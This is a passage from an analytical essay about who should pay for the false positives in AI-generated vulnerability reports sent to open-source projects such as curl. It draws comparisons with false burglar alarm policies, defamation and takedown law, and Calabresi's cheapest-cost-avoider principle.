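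curl refuses to charge. Stenberg's reasons are that taking money from many countries is complicated, that refunds and complaints would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. He adds that curl may have to do it later anyway. A platform that already pays researchers could probably solve the first two problems by holding the deposits. The third is harder, because $11 means much more to a student in a poor country than to a company. A project that keeps the deposits would also profit from rejecting true reports, so the money should go to somebody else.

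### What the AI companies have paid

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The money is meant to help maintainers handle the large number of security findings they receive, many of them from automated systems.

Contrast Security's estimate for checking its own findings works out at about $72 an hour. At that rate, the $12.5 million in grants would pay for 174,000 hours. Checking the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent by November, at two to eight hours each, would cost $0.7 million to $2.9 million, which the grants could easily cover. Checking all 37,966 of Claude's candidates would cost $5.5 million to $21.9 million, and that covers only one company's output and doesn't include any fixes.

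One of the two programmes that manage the money, Alpha-Omega, pays security engineers to work inside open-source organisations. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* lists 26 engineers in 11 ecosystems since May 2026 and projects, by extrapolating from two-week surveys, that they will validate, sort or fix about 7,300 findings in six months. That is about 11 findings a week for each engineer, or just under four hours per finding if they did nothing else, which is within Robinson's range of two to eight hours. Drupal, a system for building websites, published 256 security advisories between June and October with the help of such a team, more than in the previous 30 months.

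The grants help people who need it. But a grant is the same size however many false reports the donor sends, so it gives the donor no reason to send fewer. Companies outside the seven, and strangers using the seven companies' models, pay nothing. Kroah-Hartman, who supports the grants, said that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) describes the money as "a genuine start" and calls for AI developers to show restraint and publish more data about their scans.

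A charge for each rejected report would give senders a reason to check. A charge covering two hours at $72 an hour would be $144. Anthropic would have owed curl $576 for November's batch if only the four worthless findings counted as false, and $5,760 if all 40 findings that weren't vulnerabilities counted. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a correct report before setting a price.

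### Burglar alarms

Police forces had a similar problem long before software projects did. American police answered about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, at a cost of $1.8 billion, and 94% to 98% were false, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*. Alarm companies charged about $35 a month for monitoring. When an alarm went off and nobody gave the right code by telephone, the company called the police, who usually sent two officers for about 20 minutes. In Dallas, 14% of homes and businesses had alarms in 2004, and the other 86% helped pay for the visits.

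Many cities introduced fines for repeated false alarms, often after several free ones. In Los Angeles, the police chief wanted officers to answer only confirmed alarms, but the city chose to penalise places with two false alarms a year. The *Los Angeles Times* article "New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist" reports that calls fell by 21%, but 96% of the alarms officers answered were still false. The penalties reduced the number of alarms without making the remaining ones more reliable, and some true alarms may have disappeared too.

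A stricter rule, verified response, requires someone to confirm a break-in before the police come. The owner, a neighbour or a private guard can do it, in person or by camera. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, collected figures from eight cities.

| City | Rule began | False alarms, year before | False alarms, second year after | Change |
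|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 2004 | 16,343 | 530 | −97% |
| Salt Lake City, Utah | 2000 | 9,439 | 803 | −91% |
| Burien, Washington | 2004 | 1,041 | 119 | −89% |
| Dallas, Texas | 2006 | 57,307 | 31,358 (first year) | −45% |
| Breckenridge, Colorado | 2004 | 738 | 562 | −24% |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 2004 | 7,111 | 5,979 | −16% |
| Aurora, Colorado | 2004 | 14,311 | 13,180 | −8% |
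| Broomfield, Colorado | 2004 | 2,508 | 2,334 | −7% |

The rule had little effect in the four Colorado cities, perhaps because of exceptions or weak enforcement. Blackstone and colleagues studied Salt Lake City in detail because only its records were good enough. They combined data from similar cities without the rule to estimate what would have happened in Salt Lake City without it. Compared with that estimate, police answered 87% fewer alarm calls a year and there were 26% fewer burglaries. Police also reached other calls faster. Private guards typically arrive within 6 to 15 minutes, while the city's police had taken 40 on average.

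The burglary result is less certain than the fall in calls. American City & County's *Salt Lake Police Cut False Alarms By 90 Percent* reports that burglaries fell by 1.9% in 2001, after a recount excluded some shoplifting and other thefts, and rose by 3% in the second year. A 26% reduction is compatible with those figures only if burglaries would otherwise have risen substantially or most of the effect came later. One city can also differ from the others for reasons unrelated to alarms. The safer conclusion is that burglars did not rush to take advantage of the rule.

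Some true alarms may have gone unanswered. According to the Salt Lake City Police Department, officers answered an average of about 9,400 alarms a year from 1998 to 2000, of which 61 were valid. From 2001 to 2007 they answered about 670 a year, of which 7 were valid. The city avoided about 160 visits, or more than 100 hours of officers' time, for each valid alarm that dropped out of the figures. Many of those cases probably still reached the police, because a guard who found a broken window would report a burglary, and the police may have counted it as a burglary instead of an alarm. That would also explain why 98% to 99% of the remaining alarms were still false.

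In Austin, Texas, about 3,000 of 31,760 alarm calls in a year turned up evidence of a break-in, the Associated Press (2014) reports. The police chief cited this as proof that alarms were valuable. But false alarms can make real ones less useful by leading police to respond late. Austin officers drove to alarms at normal speed after dealing with more urgent calls, and a sergeant who had supervised the burglary unit put the chance of catching anyone by then at "next to zero".

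By 2020 only 33 North American communities had adopted verified response. Politicians often fear upsetting the local security industry, and alarm owners notice the loss of a free service more than other taxpayers notice the saving. AI companies and users of their scanners could resist similar rules for the same reason.

### Legal penalties for false claims

The police could refuse to answer unconfirmed alarms, but someone whom an AI system accuses in front of other people has no such option and may have to sue for defamation, a false statement that damages a person's reputation. Under American law, they must also prove fault, which for a public figure means proving that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

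In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the accusation neither believed nor published it. The court found that a reasonable reader who had seen OpenAI's warnings would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed. If other courts follow this reasoning, a label such as "May contain false positives" could protect a deployer without saving the receiver any work.

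Companies face more legal risk when people act on the false statement. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI summary that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result. Meta settled a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025, and Starbuck sued Google in October. By the end of 2025, no American court had ordered an AI company to pay damages for defamation.

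Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, websites generally remove material after a copyright owner complains. Section 512(f) requires anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing to pay damages and legal costs, but successful claims are rare. In 2004 Diebold, which made voting machines, paid $125,000 after using false copyright notices against people who had published its internal emails.

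The word "knowingly" is the usual obstacle to holding senders liable. In 2007 Universal demanded the removal of a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider whether a use is lawful before sending a notice, but that an honest belief that it is unlawful is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable. The case settled in 2018.

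*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that nearly 30% of a sample of automated takedown notices, mostly to Google, were of questionable validity. A deployer whose software sends notices that no one has read can say it didn't know any particular one was false. A standard that requires knowledge therefore protects least against the senders who check least, and a deployer that measures its precision may only create evidence against itself. Liability for carelessness would remove the incentive to avoid checking.

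Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a lawsuit or proof of what the sender knew. Online platforms must warn people or organisations that frequently send "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints, then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable time. Platforms must consider the number of unfounded submissions, their share of the sender's total, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the sender's intent. That share is close to one minus the sender's precision, so the law already contains a rough precision threshold.

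The rule also applies to people who appeal against a platform's decision. The 1.5 million YouTube suspensions mentioned earlier were for unfounded appeals, so they fell on people the platform had flagged, not on people who had flagged others. Because a notice must be "manifestly" unfounded, an AI-written notice that looks careful may not trigger the rule until somebody has spent time checking it. Article 23 doesn't cover bug reports.

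### Who can avoid the error most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention would cost less than the accident.

Suppose a scan yields 20 findings, one of them real. A sender who tests each for ten minutes spends 3.3 hours. If the tests expose 17 of the 19 false findings, the receiver gets three reports and spends two hours on each. Together they spend 9.3 hours, compared with 40 if the sender tests nothing. The sender can rule out false findings in less time than the receiver, even if each test takes an hour.

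The answer changes with the kind of error.

| Error | Who can avoid it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| The attack doesn't work | Sender | Run it on the current version |
| The project doesn't regard the fault as a vulnerability | Sender, once the receiver has written down its rules | Give the rules to the model before it reports |
| The receiver has the same report in a private queue | Receiver, or a body that sees many queues | Compare new reports with old ones |
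| A benefit claimant is still working in the country | The agency that holds the payroll records | Check the records before writing to the claimant |

The second row requires a little work from the receiver, but only once. A security engineer at the Rust Foundation, whose advice Alpha-Omega links to, recommends that a project state in one sentence what it is and isn't for. The sender could have avoided the three false positives in curl's May batch by reading the existing documentation.

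Catching duplicates requires someone who can see everyone's reports. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes at least five industry projects to secure open-source software that companies announced within about two months, and a clearing house that the US government launched in July. The article also shows how much work these bodies face. Security emails to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. An executive at the security company Chainguard says banks are using AI to find flaws they aren't equipped to fix. Unless a clearing house removes duplicates and false reports before forwarding the rest, it will only add another queue.

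When the sender and receiver belong to the same organisation, nobody has to argue about who handles the false positives. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans of its own projects that produced few false positives. Each finding came with a separately reviewed patch, and the foundation ordered the findings by how people use the software. Each project's volunteers still had to assess the findings, but could do so on their own timetable.

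### When the receiver has its own AI

A sender might argue that receivers can now use AI to check reports themselves. Suppose a project gets 1,000 reports, 50 of them real, and needs two hours to review each. An AI check that rejects 90% of the false reports and two of the real ones leaves 143 to review, which cuts the work from 2,000 hours to 286. At $2 per report, the checks cost the project $2,000.

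The sender could have run the same check for the same $2,000 and never sent the rejected reports. But the receiver can't rely on the sender's claim to have run it, and a receiver with a private queue can also search that queue for duplicates. It may be cheapest for the receiver, or the platform that hosts the reports, to run the check and bill anyone who submits in bulk.

An AI check is also less independent than it looks. In curl's May batch, the model missed its own errors when it checked the code a second time. If the receiver runs a similar model with the same information, it may miss them too. The second check would be more useful if the model also had the receiver's own rules and past decisions. curl already has AI tools review proposed code changes, and Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that they catch real bugs but do not replace human reviewers.

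None of this helps a flagged person who can't see the evidence. If a company closes someone's account over a photograph it doesn't identify, that person has nothing to give an AI, however good the AI is. The company has the photograph, so it can avoid the mistake at far lower cost than anyone else.

### Whether charges silence true reports

Any burden on senders will discourage some people whose reports are correct. The kernel's rules allow for this: people who are unsure whether a bug is a security matter should report it privately, because the team would rather look at a borderline report than miss a real flaw.

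Under the deposit formula, a deposit matched to the reward stops only reports too unlikely to be right to justify the receiver's time. The right deposit shrinks with the reward, so it is zero for someone who finds a flaw by chance and reports it without wanting a reward. Even $11 might stop that person from reporting it. A flat entry fee is therefore a bad idea, because it deters volunteers more than companies that sell scanning software and profit from each finding.

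A better rule would let every sender make a few mistakes a year for free. Cities were wrong to allow free false alarms, because each alarm owner had bought a device that would keep going off. A free allowance suits bug reports much better, because most people who write to curl are doing so for the first time. Allowing three rejected reports a year would cover nearly all of them, while a company that sends thousands of unreviewed findings would pay for almost every error. The company could split its reports among many accounts, so platforms would have to verify the identity of bulk senders.

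Even a small charge for honest mistakes could do more harm than good when a report might save a life, especially where the law requires companies to report. A regulator could still charge companies for carelessness, such as sending a match that nobody has looked at or leaving out a location the company has. This would encourage companies to improve their reports without giving them a reason to stay silent about a child in danger.
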